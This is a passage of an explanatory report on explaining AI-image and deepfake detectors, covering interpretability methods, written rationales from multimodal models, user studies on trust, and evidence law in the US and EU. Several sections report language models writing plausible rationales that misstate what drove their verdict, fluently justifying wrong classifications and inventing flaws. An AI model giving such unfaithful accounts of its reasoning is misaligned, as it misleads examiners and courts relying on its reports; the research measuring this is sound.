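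The masks are also an unreliable record of what changed. Kuturin and colleagues compared the pictures before and after editing and found that changes often extended beyond the region they had specified. For objects inserted with GPT Image 2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, compared with 1.14% for the inpainting tool Flux and 0.19% for Bria, another inpainting tool. A map could therefore score lower for highlighting pixels that the tool had altered.

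Overlap is still a sensible measure for someone who knows that a picture contains an edit and wants to find it. Kuturin and colleagues recommend their region ensemble for locating edits, not for explaining the detector's verdict. Overlap has no meaning for a fully generated picture, which has no unedited part.

Overlap would be a fairer test of faithfulness on edited pictures with the original background restored, as long as the detector still classified them as fake. The background would no longer contain the decoder's trace, so a faithful map should usually be bright on the edit or the seam around it. Few pictures would qualify with Corvi2023, which missed most of these edits, but more would qualify with B-Free.

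## Can a detector's internal features be read, or its reasons put into words?

Even a good heatmap of the car door only shows the claims handler where the evidence is, and the handler also wants to know what it is. To find out, some researchers examine the features inside a trained detector. Others build networks that compare a picture with stored examples, or have a language model write out the reasons. All of these methods give explanations a person can follow, but the explanations may not identify what caused the verdict.

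### One neuron, several patterns

The obvious way to read a detector is to find out what each of its units, or neurons, responds to. Network dissection automates this by recording where in many pictures a neuron is most active, comparing those areas with areas that people have labelled, such as "nose" or "hair", and naming the neuron after the label that overlaps best. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) mentions that Nazneen Mansoor and Alexander Iliev applied this method in 2025 to networks retrained on forensic data, including ResNet-50. The method can only find concepts on its list of labels, so it can't name a neuron "ripple that repeats every 8 pixels" unless somebody has labelled ripples.

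Many neurons also have no single meaning. One neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns (*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it has to represent each feature with a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and every trace activates two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six traces, and each neuron responds to three unrelated ones. This works as long as the traces rarely occur together.

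A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the combinations. It is a small network trained on the activations x of one layer. An encoder f turns them into a new list of numbers, usually a longer one, and a decoder g turns that list back into activations. Training minimises this quantity:

‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in the new list, which keeps most of them at zero for any one picture. In the example, a good autoencoder would have six units, one for each trace. The unit for the first pair could compute max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), which is 1 when neurons 1 and 2 are both active and 0 when only one is.

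The formula has no term for the verdict or for human concepts. If a generator's ripple and missing sensor noise always occur together, the formula penalizes one unit for both less than two separate units. A unit can also represent something that the detector's later layers don't use. The aircraft paper therefore recommends changing a learned feature and observing the effect, as well as looking at the pictures that activate it most.

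### Sparse features in a face detector

Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, trained sparse autoencoders on a detector built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with two billion weights that handles both pictures and text. They used 250 real and 250 fake faces. To find out what the units responded to, they added four kinds of flaw to ten faces, each at eight levels of severity. The flaws were warped facial features, mismatched lighting, blur around the edge of the face and mismatched colour.

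Over 80% of the 16,384 units had a correlation below 0.2 with the severity of the flaws, and only a few hundred were above 0.5. Among these exceptions, one unit detected warping and another tracked blur. Real faces with added flaws activated the same units, so these units respond to the flaw itself and not to forgery. A real photo blurred by a claimant's unsteady hand could activate a blur unit too.

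Sahoo and Junkin also tested whether the features affect the verdict. They shifted the detector's activations along selected features, a technique called steering. Accuracy rose as they increased the shift, up to a point, and fell when they shifted them the other way. This is evidence of a causal effect, but they report no comparison with a random shift of the same size.

The study has other weaknesses. Its autoencoders were smaller than the layers they described, with one unit for every eight activations, but they are usually larger. In the four-neuron example, a smaller autoencoder couldn't give each of the six traces its own unit. The largest autoencoder in the study had over 30 units for every training picture, which makes accidental patterns likely. The share of units active for a typical picture is given as 5–15% in the main text but 20.8% in the appendix. The four image flaws the study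 examined were also all visible to people and chosen beforehand. The study is therefore more useful as a demonstration of how such an analysis could work than as evidence of what detectors rely on.

### Sixteen concepts in a detector's vocabulary

Vanian and colleagues didn't choose the cues beforehand. They analysed Xception, a convolutional network trained on the face videos of FaceForensics++, and had software find 16 "concepts" in one of its later layers. Each concept has one direction for detecting it and another for the way the network represents it. Concept i is present in a patch with activations x if:

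wᵢ · x − bᵢ > 0

Here wᵢ is the detecting direction and bᵢ is a threshold. The researchers gave the concepts names such as "fake-mouth" and "real-nose" after checking which parts of the face each one overlapped, whether it pushed the verdict towards "real" or "fake", and which five faces activated it most.

To test the concepts, they took the activations for one face and replaced the amounts of all 16 concepts with those from a second face, leaving the part that the concepts don't describe unchanged. The detector classified the result the same way as the second face 87.34% of the time. In another test, adding or removing selected concepts corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes.

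These interventions change the inside of the detector directly, so they are better evidence about causes than a map that looks right. But the 87.34% should be compared with a baseline of about 66%, which is how often two faces would already share a verdict if the pairs were random and the verdicts mostly correct, since about 78% of the test pictures were fake. Swapping 16 concepts together also can't show that any single concept matters. About 25 directions cover 90% of the variation in that layer, so 16 others might carry enough information to reproduce the verdict, regardless of their labels. Repeating the transplant with 16 arbitrary directions that capture as much variation would test whether the choice of concepts matters.

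The concepts also explain some forgeries better than others. The table shows the share of test pictures that contained each of four concepts.

| Concept | Real | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-nose | 1.1% | 91.4% | 60.5% | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| Fake-mouth | 13.0% | 81.7% | 31.5% | 78.7% | 14.9% |
| Fake-skin | 3.4% | 66.4% | 5.9% | 75.6% | 4.0% |
| Real-nose | 91.8% | 5.4% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 83.5% |

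NeuralTextures fakes look almost like real faces when described with these concepts. Either the detector misses many of them, or it detects them by something other than the presence of these concepts.

### When the cue has no name

The name "fake-mouth" gives a place and a verdict, but not the reason for the verdict. The mouth could be blurred, lack sensor noise or contain compression marks. The place is also approximate, because of all the parts of the face, the concept overlaps most with the lower lip, and the IoU there is only 0.07. One of the 16 concepts has no name and wasn't present in any picture, yet its sensitivity score links it to "real" as strongly as almost any other concept.

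*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a stricter approach to detectors of AI-written text, keeping only the features that pass a threshold for human interpretability and training a small classifier on those. The readable features showed that detectors often rely on very specific word sequences and formatting, shortcuts that may not carry over to other kinds of text.

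The same filter could discard the best evidence when applied to images. Ripples and noise patterns are hard to recognise in example pictures, so features that respond to them might fail the threshold. An expert could instead describe such a feature by what changes it. If feature 1,107 of the insurer's detector rises whenever someone saves a genuine photograph as a JPEG, and stays the same when a generator re-renders it, the feature measures compression, even if nobody can see the pattern it responds to.

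### Networks that compare a picture with examples

A prototype network has its reasons built in. Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019 and tested it on the CUB birds. The network turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers and compares it with prototypes, which are lists taken from patches of training pictures. If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is:

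s = log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)]

With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the picture, and a species' logit is a weighted sum of these values. A birdwatcher can then see that the network labeled the bird "Blue Grosbeak" largely because its wing matched a wing in a particular training photograph.

The comparison is part of the calculation, unlike a heatmap made afterwards. Its terms add up to the logit, and deleting one prototype changes the logit by a known amount. In bird classification, the design lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary networks of the same type, and combining several prototype networks raised it again.

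For deepfake videos, Loc Trinh and colleagues built the Dynamic Prototype Network, whose prototypes are short sequences that can show flicker and other flaws over time. Sahoo and Junkin describe its accuracy as competitive. ProtoExplorer, by Merel de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues, lets an analyst inspect and refine the prototypes. Vanian and colleagues object that such systems can't explain a detector already in use, because they need special layers.

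A deeper objection is that the network compares lists of numbers, while the person compares two patches by eye. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that JPEG compression can change a prototype network's similarity scores even when people see no difference between the pictures. This mismatch is a defect in a bird classifier, but it is almost unavoidable in a forensic classifier, because the evidence consists of differences that people can't see. The insurer's software might show the dent next to one from a known fake, and the claims handler would compare their shapes, even though the software matched the patches by their JPEG seams.

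Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed a remedy, also in 2021. They alter the colour, shape, texture or contrast of a picture and report which change lowers the similarity most, so the explanation includes why two patches match. A forensic version could add compression, resizing and noise. Another remedy is to train on compressed pictures so that compression matters less, but this may also teach the network to ignore genuine traces. Neither remedy helps with a trace that covers the whole frame, because many patches would match a prototype almost equally well and the network would show only the one that scored slightly higher.

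### Verdicts with a written reason

Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text, so they can give a verdict on an image and a rationale in ordinary sentences. SIDA (2025) produces both with a single model, while AIGI-Holmes (2025) passes cues from the detection stage to a language model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *EviDet* that neither kind of system tests whether the prediction rests on the cues given in the text.

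Most of these models learn by imitating reference explanations. For *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), six annotators drew boxes around visible flaws in 1,500 fake pictures and added short descriptions, which GPT-4o-mini turned into a finished text. The annotators knew that the pictures were fake and, for edited ones, what the editing tool had been told to do. *VRAG-DFD* (2026) treats rationales written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the gold standard. *SPARED* (2026) warns that a detector trained on fixed texts can learn the phrasing without finding the evidence, and rewards its own model only for correct verdicts.

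Developers often score these explanations by how closely the words match a human answer. In *Explaining Without Forgetting*, Apostolidis, Kaltsios and Mezaris (2026) feed the last feature map of an existing detector into the language model Qwen3-VL-4B. They tested it on questions about faces, using BLEU-4, which measures matching runs of up to four words and is 1 for a perfect match. Their best version scored 0.680, compared with 0.498 for the best earlier system. But Qwen3-VL-4B with no detector attached, trained only on the human answers, scored 0.573, although it classified just 75% of the faces correctly. So a model can beat the earlier systems on this measure by learning how people talk about fake faces.

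The detector's features improved the text. The verdicts in the text agreed with the detector's on 88.0–98.8% of the test pictures, but Apostolidis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the wording reflects the detector's evidence. In one of their examples, a person called a nose fake because it lacked pores and fine lines, while the model called it fake because it looked curved.

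### What the 2026 challenge rewarded

Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, report on a competition at the conference ACM Multimedia. Teams had to classify 200,000 hidden test pictures and write two explanations of each, one for specialists and a simpler one for everyone else. Verdicts counted for half of the final score and explanations for the other half:

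explanation score = 0.4 × E_ref + 0.6 × (G_entity + G_evidence)/2

E_ref measures similarity to the reference texts and, for the simpler explanation, readability. For the other two scores, a language model lists the objects and claims in both texts and checks whether each is supported by the other text. Suppose an explanation makes three claims about the evidence, two of which the reference supports, and covers two of the reference's four claims. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2, which combine to give an evidence score of 0.57.

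The winning team, Pixel Sleuth, scored 0.94 for detection and 0.42 for evidence. The runner-up detected fakes slightly better but explained them less well. The leading teams used separate models for the verdict and the explanation. If a team switched to a completely different detector but kept its texts, its explanation score would stay the same, because the formula does not depend on what the detector computed.

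The score therefore measures plausibility. Suppose the claimant painted in the dent with an inpainting tool, and the detector responds mainly to the re-rendered background, as Corvi2023 did. A faithful explanation would describe a statistical trace across the door and the sky, but a reference text would probably describe a wrong shadow under the dent. The faithful explanation would then get an evidence score of 0, while one that falsely said the detector relied on the shadow could get 1.

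Better ways of judging explanations still don't show whether an explanation gives the detector's actual reasons. Kuckreja and colleagues trained a model to rate explanations, and it agreed with people on which of two was better 98.9% of the time. But it rates each explanation using the picture and the correct label, without access to the detector. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models invent flaws by comparing their explanations with flaws that people have marked. This can expose a false description, but an explanation can correctly describe a flaw that played no part in the verdict.

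### Do the words match what moved the verdict?

EviDet comes closer to testing this. Its detector gives each of 1,024 patches an evidence score e between 0 and 1, and weights the patch by 1 + e when it averages the patches for the verdict. The detector is trained to keep the probability of "fake" high when only the high-scoring patches remain and to lower it when they are removed. The table shows how far that probability fell in tests with different maps.

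| Map | Only the top patches kept | Top patches removed |
|---|---|---|
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |
| Attention | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Random | 0.062 | 0.054 |

The evidence map has an advantage here because the detector trained on almost the same test. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without that training. In that version, removing the top 20% of patches lowered the probability by 0.404, while removing a random 20% hardly changed it, so the highlighted patches did affect the verdict. But they weren't enough for it on their own, because keeping only the top 20% lowered the probability by 0.553, while keeping a random 20% didn't lower it at all.

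A language model then writes the explanation, and the software favours words that become more likely when the model receives the map. With the default setting, a word's score is the square of its probability with the map, divided by its probability without the map. If "lighting" has a probability of 0.3 either way, it scores 0.3. If "boundary" rises from 0.1 without the map to 0.2 with it, it scores 0.4 and ranks above "lighting". On TriDF, this reduced the hallucination rate from 0.726 to 0.540, while SIDA's rate was 0.856.

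The removal tests check only the map, not the text. In one failure, the map was correctly brightest on an edited stop sign, but the text also described the post and two pedestrians as edited. In another, the detector classified a generated picture of a tent as real, and the text described its light and shadows as natural. The language model receives the detector's classification before it starts writing, so it can fluently justify a wrong one.

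Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, tested whether the area named in a model's written rationale affects its verdict. The model writes the rationale before the verdict, and its training rewards only the correct label and format. In 50 correctly classified pictures, they masked the named area and, separately, a matched area of the same face, such as the other eye. The error, meaning 1 minus the probability of the correct class, was 45% larger when they masked the named area. For example, if masking the matched area left an error of 0.10, masking the named one would leave about 0.145.

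This is direct evidence, which few other studies provide, that the places named in the text matter more than comparable ones. But 50 pictures are a small sample, and the test can't confirm the stated reason, because if the text cites a glassy look in the eyes, the mask also removes every invisible trace in the same pixels.

Writing a rationale first also made the model's verdicts worse, lowering its AUC from 93.50% to 81.63%. An insurer would naturally use the direct answer and ask for the rationale separately, but the rationale would then come from a different run of the model, which might reach a different verdict.

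Tests on general-purpose models give more reason for caution. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) includes cases in which a model correctly detects that two pictures differ but gives the wrong reason, such as calling a change of colour a change of position. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that training models on written rationales raised the groundedness of their texts from 61.5% to 79.3% but reduced the models' sensitivity to changes in the cited evidence from 75.1% to 65.7%. The reasons therefore looked better after training but were less closely tied to the answers.

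The most direct check treats a model's explanation as a prediction, by changing the things it cites and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change to match. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) did this with an inpainting tool in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, and found substantial gaps in faithfulness on 120 questions about everyday pictures. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) found such gaps again in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, on a larger benchmark that included driving scenes and spatial reasoning.

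A forensic version of this test can't use the inpainting tool as is, because the tool leaves traces of its own. If the insurer's software cited a wrong shadow under the dent, someone would have to correct the shadow by hand, make an equally large change elsewhere on the door as a control, and save all the versions the same way. If only the corrected shadow lowered the score, the explanation would have passed the test. If neither change lowered it, the shadow might still matter, because another trace could be enough to keep the score high.

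## Do explanations help examiners, and what do courts require?

A heatmap or written reason that isn't perfectly faithful could still help the claims handler decide when to overrule the detector. Researchers can measure this by showing people a classifier's answers, with and without explanations, and counting how often they correctly accept or reject each answer.

### Judging a classifier's labels with and without heatmaps

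Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, ran such an experiment with 320 members of the public. About half judged ImageNet photographs of everyday objects, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds, a fine-grained task. Each person saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

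One group received no further help. Two groups also saw a heatmap of the network, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. Another group saw, as a trivial control, a map of the most prominent object, made by software that did not use the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph in the network's internal representation.

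The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and another third wrongly. The rest were adversarial photographs, to which the researchers had added faint noise that made the network mislabel them. The table gives the average accuracy of the people in each group.

| Help shown | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
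| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and map of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

With images of everyday objects, none of the three maps changed people's accuracy by more than 1.5 points, and similar examples helped more. With images of dogs, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar examples did significantly worse than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have given a score of about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

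A real classifier makes fewer mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday objects, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a map were right up to 88.77% of the time. But the map made without using the classifier also improved accuracy, so at least part of the gain did not come from information about the network.

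On dogs, the same kind of rule scored 81.14%. People shown only the network's confidence did worse than the rule, as did people who were also shown a map. Only people shown similar examples did better, at 82.88%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most people know everyday objects well enough to correct the network but don't know dog breeds. The claims handler is more like someone judging dog breeds, because a person can't check an invisible trace by eye. Similar examples probably wouldn't help the handler. They work by letting people see a mismatch, such as a bird that lacks the colours of the predicted species, but a handler shown three known fakes with dented doors would see the dents and not the trace.

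Eleven machine learning researchers also did the task on everyday objects. The five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, and the six shown similar examples averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that knowing how a heatmap works makes it more useful.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether common measures of heatmap quality predict people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the correlation between accuracy and the map's overlap with the object was 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both tasks, the correlations with all three measures tested were between −0.12 and 0.07. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that improving the overlap score will lead to better decisions.

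### More trust without better judgement

An explanation can make people accept more of a classifier's verdicts without helping them tell which ones are correct. Suppose the claims handler accepts 90% of the detector's correct verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones without a heatmap, but 95% and 80% with one. The table shows how many of 100 decisions the handler gets right.

| Detector's own accuracy | Without the heatmap | With the heatmap |
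|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82 | 80 |
| 95% | 88 | about 91 |

In the second row, the handler catches only one wrong verdict in five with the heatmap, down from one in two, even though the heatmap seems to help. Studies therefore need to report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, which did not measure trust, people who saw explanations of the network tended to accept its labels more often. On the adversarial dog images, this often meant agreeing with a wrong label. The map of the prominent object instead made people reject more labels.

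*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, studied trust more directly, with nearly 1,000 participants. It tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, including the prototype network ProtoPNet, on tasks that included the CUB birds. The explanations made people trust the predictions even when these were wrong, and people could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. So if the detector wrongly classifies a genuine photograph as fake, a heatmap over the dent may make the claims handler less likely to notice the error.

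Besides looking at the heatmap, a trained examiner can, for example, inspect the file's metadata or ask for the original. Those steps can expose a mistake because they bring in evidence from outside the detector, whereas a heatmap is computed from the same network and pixels as the verdict.

### What Rule 702 requires

Suppose the insurer rejects the claim, the claimant sues in a US federal court, and the insurer offers the detector's "97% fake" as evidence. If an expert witness presents the result, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies. The insurer must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony meets four conditions:

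- it will help the judge or jury decide the case;
- it is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Judges often use the factors from the Supreme Court decision *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. The rule does not require anyone to identify the features of a picture that produced a score. For the car door, the rule's last condition is probably the hardest to meet. A low error rate on uncompressed photographs would not show that the detector works on pictures from the insurer's web form.

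The rule doesn't clearly apply if the insurer has no expert and calls an employee who merely ran the software. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, describes this gap in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). An opposing lawyer can't cross-examine software, and the employee may have no idea how it works.

### Rule 707 and the October session

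The committee's proposed solution was a new Rule 707. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the published version, which applied the four conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until 16 February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings.

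Some commenters said that there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Testimony in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules objected to the borrowed wording because courts would have to adapt conditions written for human experts to models and algorithms.

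On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the rule but decided not to publish it for another round of comments. Its parent body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), therefore had no version to approve when it met on 3–4 June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the opposing party. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. According to a draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether its output is reproducible, and whether independent evaluators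 and the opposing party have access to it.

The note also discusses systems whose results nobody can explain. It attributes this to machines that have learned to program themselves, which describes the insurer's detector poorly because its weights stopped changing when training ended. According to the note, a judge should usually find that an unexplainable system has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the result can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies.

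The committee planned to put the draft to technology experts in the autumn, along with a possible rule on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the session in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Brinsa points out that this is a prediction and not a proof. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Both speakers have worked on labelling AI content at its source, the main alternative to detection, so they know the problem well but also have a professional interest in that alternative.

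The session has not brought either rule close to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Until a new rule takes effect, the insurer's employee can try to present the score without an expert, and the judge will have to decide which existing rule applies to it.

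### When the photograph itself is in dispute

The claimant also has to get the photograph admitted as evidence. Under Rule 901, testimony from someone who saw the damage is usually enough. The draft Rule 901(c) would require more if the insurer presented enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the photograph. The claimant would then have to convince the judge that the photograph was more likely than not authentic, and a witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough.

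Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's texts, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support the insurer's challenge. As Brinsa notes, at most two concern what someone can see or hear in the item itself. Most concern its history, such as missing metadata, gaps in custody or the absence of the original file. The list doesn't include a detector's score. It does include unexplained compression artefacts, but in the car door image these could come from the insurer's own web form.

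The committee has held this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, 15 of the 931 judges who responded reported that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to an indictment. Nobody has established that AI produced them, and Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed them.

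### An explanation or an error rate?

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) that forensic algorithms should be interpretable so that defendants can examine and contest the evidence against them. They also reject the assumption that a black box must be more accurate than a model people can understand. Others prioritize measured performance. Some commenters on Rule 707, for example, argued that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability even without an expert.

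The car door example shows what Garrett and Rudin want to protect. Suppose the insurer used an interpretable detector that added up three named measurements. Missing sensor noise contributed 2.5 to the logit, signs of double compression 0.7 and a spectral ripple 0.3, for a total of 3.5, or "97% fake". The claimant's expert could photograph other cars with the same phone and show that its software always removes that much noise. Without the 2.5, the logit would be 1.0 and the probability 73%. The expert could not do this with a ResNet-50, because neither the network nor a heatmap of it has a named term to remove.

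But the court can't tell from the formula how strong a logit of 1.0 is as evidence. Perhaps a third of genuine photographs from the web form score that high, and only a test can establish the proportion. Errors occurred in matching photographs to phones even though the formula was published, and the marketplace detector's hand-designed measurements responded to compression.

Now suppose that the insurer keeps its ResNet-50 and tests it properly. It collects 1,000 genuine damage photographs and 1,000 fakes, puts them all through the web form, and finds that the detector flags 20 of the genuine pictures and 900 of the fakes. A "fake" verdict is then 45 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photograph:

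(900/1,000) / (20/1,000) = 45

If one claim in ten includes a fake, the odds of a fake rise from 1:9 to 45:9, a probability of 83%. If only one claim in a hundred does, the probability is 31%. Both are lower than the 97% on the handler's screen. The test gives a court a measure of how strong the verdict is as evidence, which no heatmap can provide.

An error rate is an average, though, and the claimant can object that it doesn't fit this photograph. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 genuine photographs came from the claimant's model of phone, and the detector flagged 10 of them. The false alarm rate is then 20% for that phone and about 1% for the others, although the overall rate is still 2%. Testing can reveal this only if someone sorts the results by phone. Knowing that the detector responds to missing noise would give them a reason to do so.

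The validation study also has to define "fake" in a way that fits the insurer's question. If it treats any picture processed by an AI tool as fake, flagging a photograph of a real dent with a retouched number plate counts as a correct detection. The insurer needs to know whether the dent is real, and the 2% figure doesn't show that.

The case for putting error rates first is stronger for detectors that rely on invisible traces. A court cannot weigh a detector's result without an error rate, even if the formula is readable, and testing can provide an estimate of that rate even for a black box. Garrett and Rudin's argument is stronger for tools that combine a few named facts, because a defendant can check each one.

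Garrett and Rudin's goals for defendants also depend on access to the detector. If the claimant's expert could run the ResNet-50, they could photograph 300 genuine dents with the same phone, put the photographs through the web form and count the false alarms. If there were none, the expert could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Thirty false alarms would badly damage the insurer's case, even if nobody had interpreted the model's weights. The expert can't run this test if the company refuses access to its detector, whether or not it supplies a heatmap.

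The draft note to Rule 707 supports a similar conclusion. It expresses distrust of systems that nobody can explain, but makes an exception for validated ones. Every current detector built on a deep network would need that exception, so in practice the outcome of a dispute under the rule would depend on whether the validation matched the case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI, including its use by law enforcement authorities to evaluate the reliability of evidence when they investigate or prosecute crimes. A detector that the police used to investigate the claimant for fraud would probably qualify, but the same detector would not fall under this entry if the insurer used it to settle a claim.

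The Act combines elements of both positions. Providers of high-risk systems must use suitable and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. People who oversee the system must be able to disregard its output and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments with dogs and birds suggest that a heatmap could meet the requirement for interpretable output while strengthening that tendency.

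Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision about them if it was based on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The police could perhaps meet this by explaining that a detector flagged the photograph, that an examiner reviewed it, and that they also relied on a repair shop's records. The wording does not clearly entitle the claimant to know which features of the image raised the score.

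The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. For systems on this list, the new date is 2 December 2027.

### A detection tool for courts

A two-year Canadian project is trying to give courts a free, open-source detector. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) reports on its progress about halfway through. The team, co-directed by Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, has combined several leading algorithms that vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman has tried the system in two real-life situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

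Voting can work well when the algorithms' errors are independent. If five such detectors are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But detectors trained on similar collections can rely on the same shortcut, and then five matching votes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If processing has erased the traces and each detector's output is effectively a coin flip, the votes split three to two in 62.5% of cases.

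Grossman's explanation is that evidence gets lost. A picture posted on social media is compressed and probably loses its metadata, and forwarding it by email changes the data again. By the time a case reaches court, perhaps three years later, the original has often disappeared. Two trials are too few to show how often the algorithms will disagree, but these conditions are common for evidence.

The team now expects any tool to need support from law, regulation and public education. Grossman says a court would still need someone who can testify "why they think what they think". If the algorithms gave conflicting results for the car door, that witness would have to rely on other evidence, such as the original camera file or an inspection of the car.
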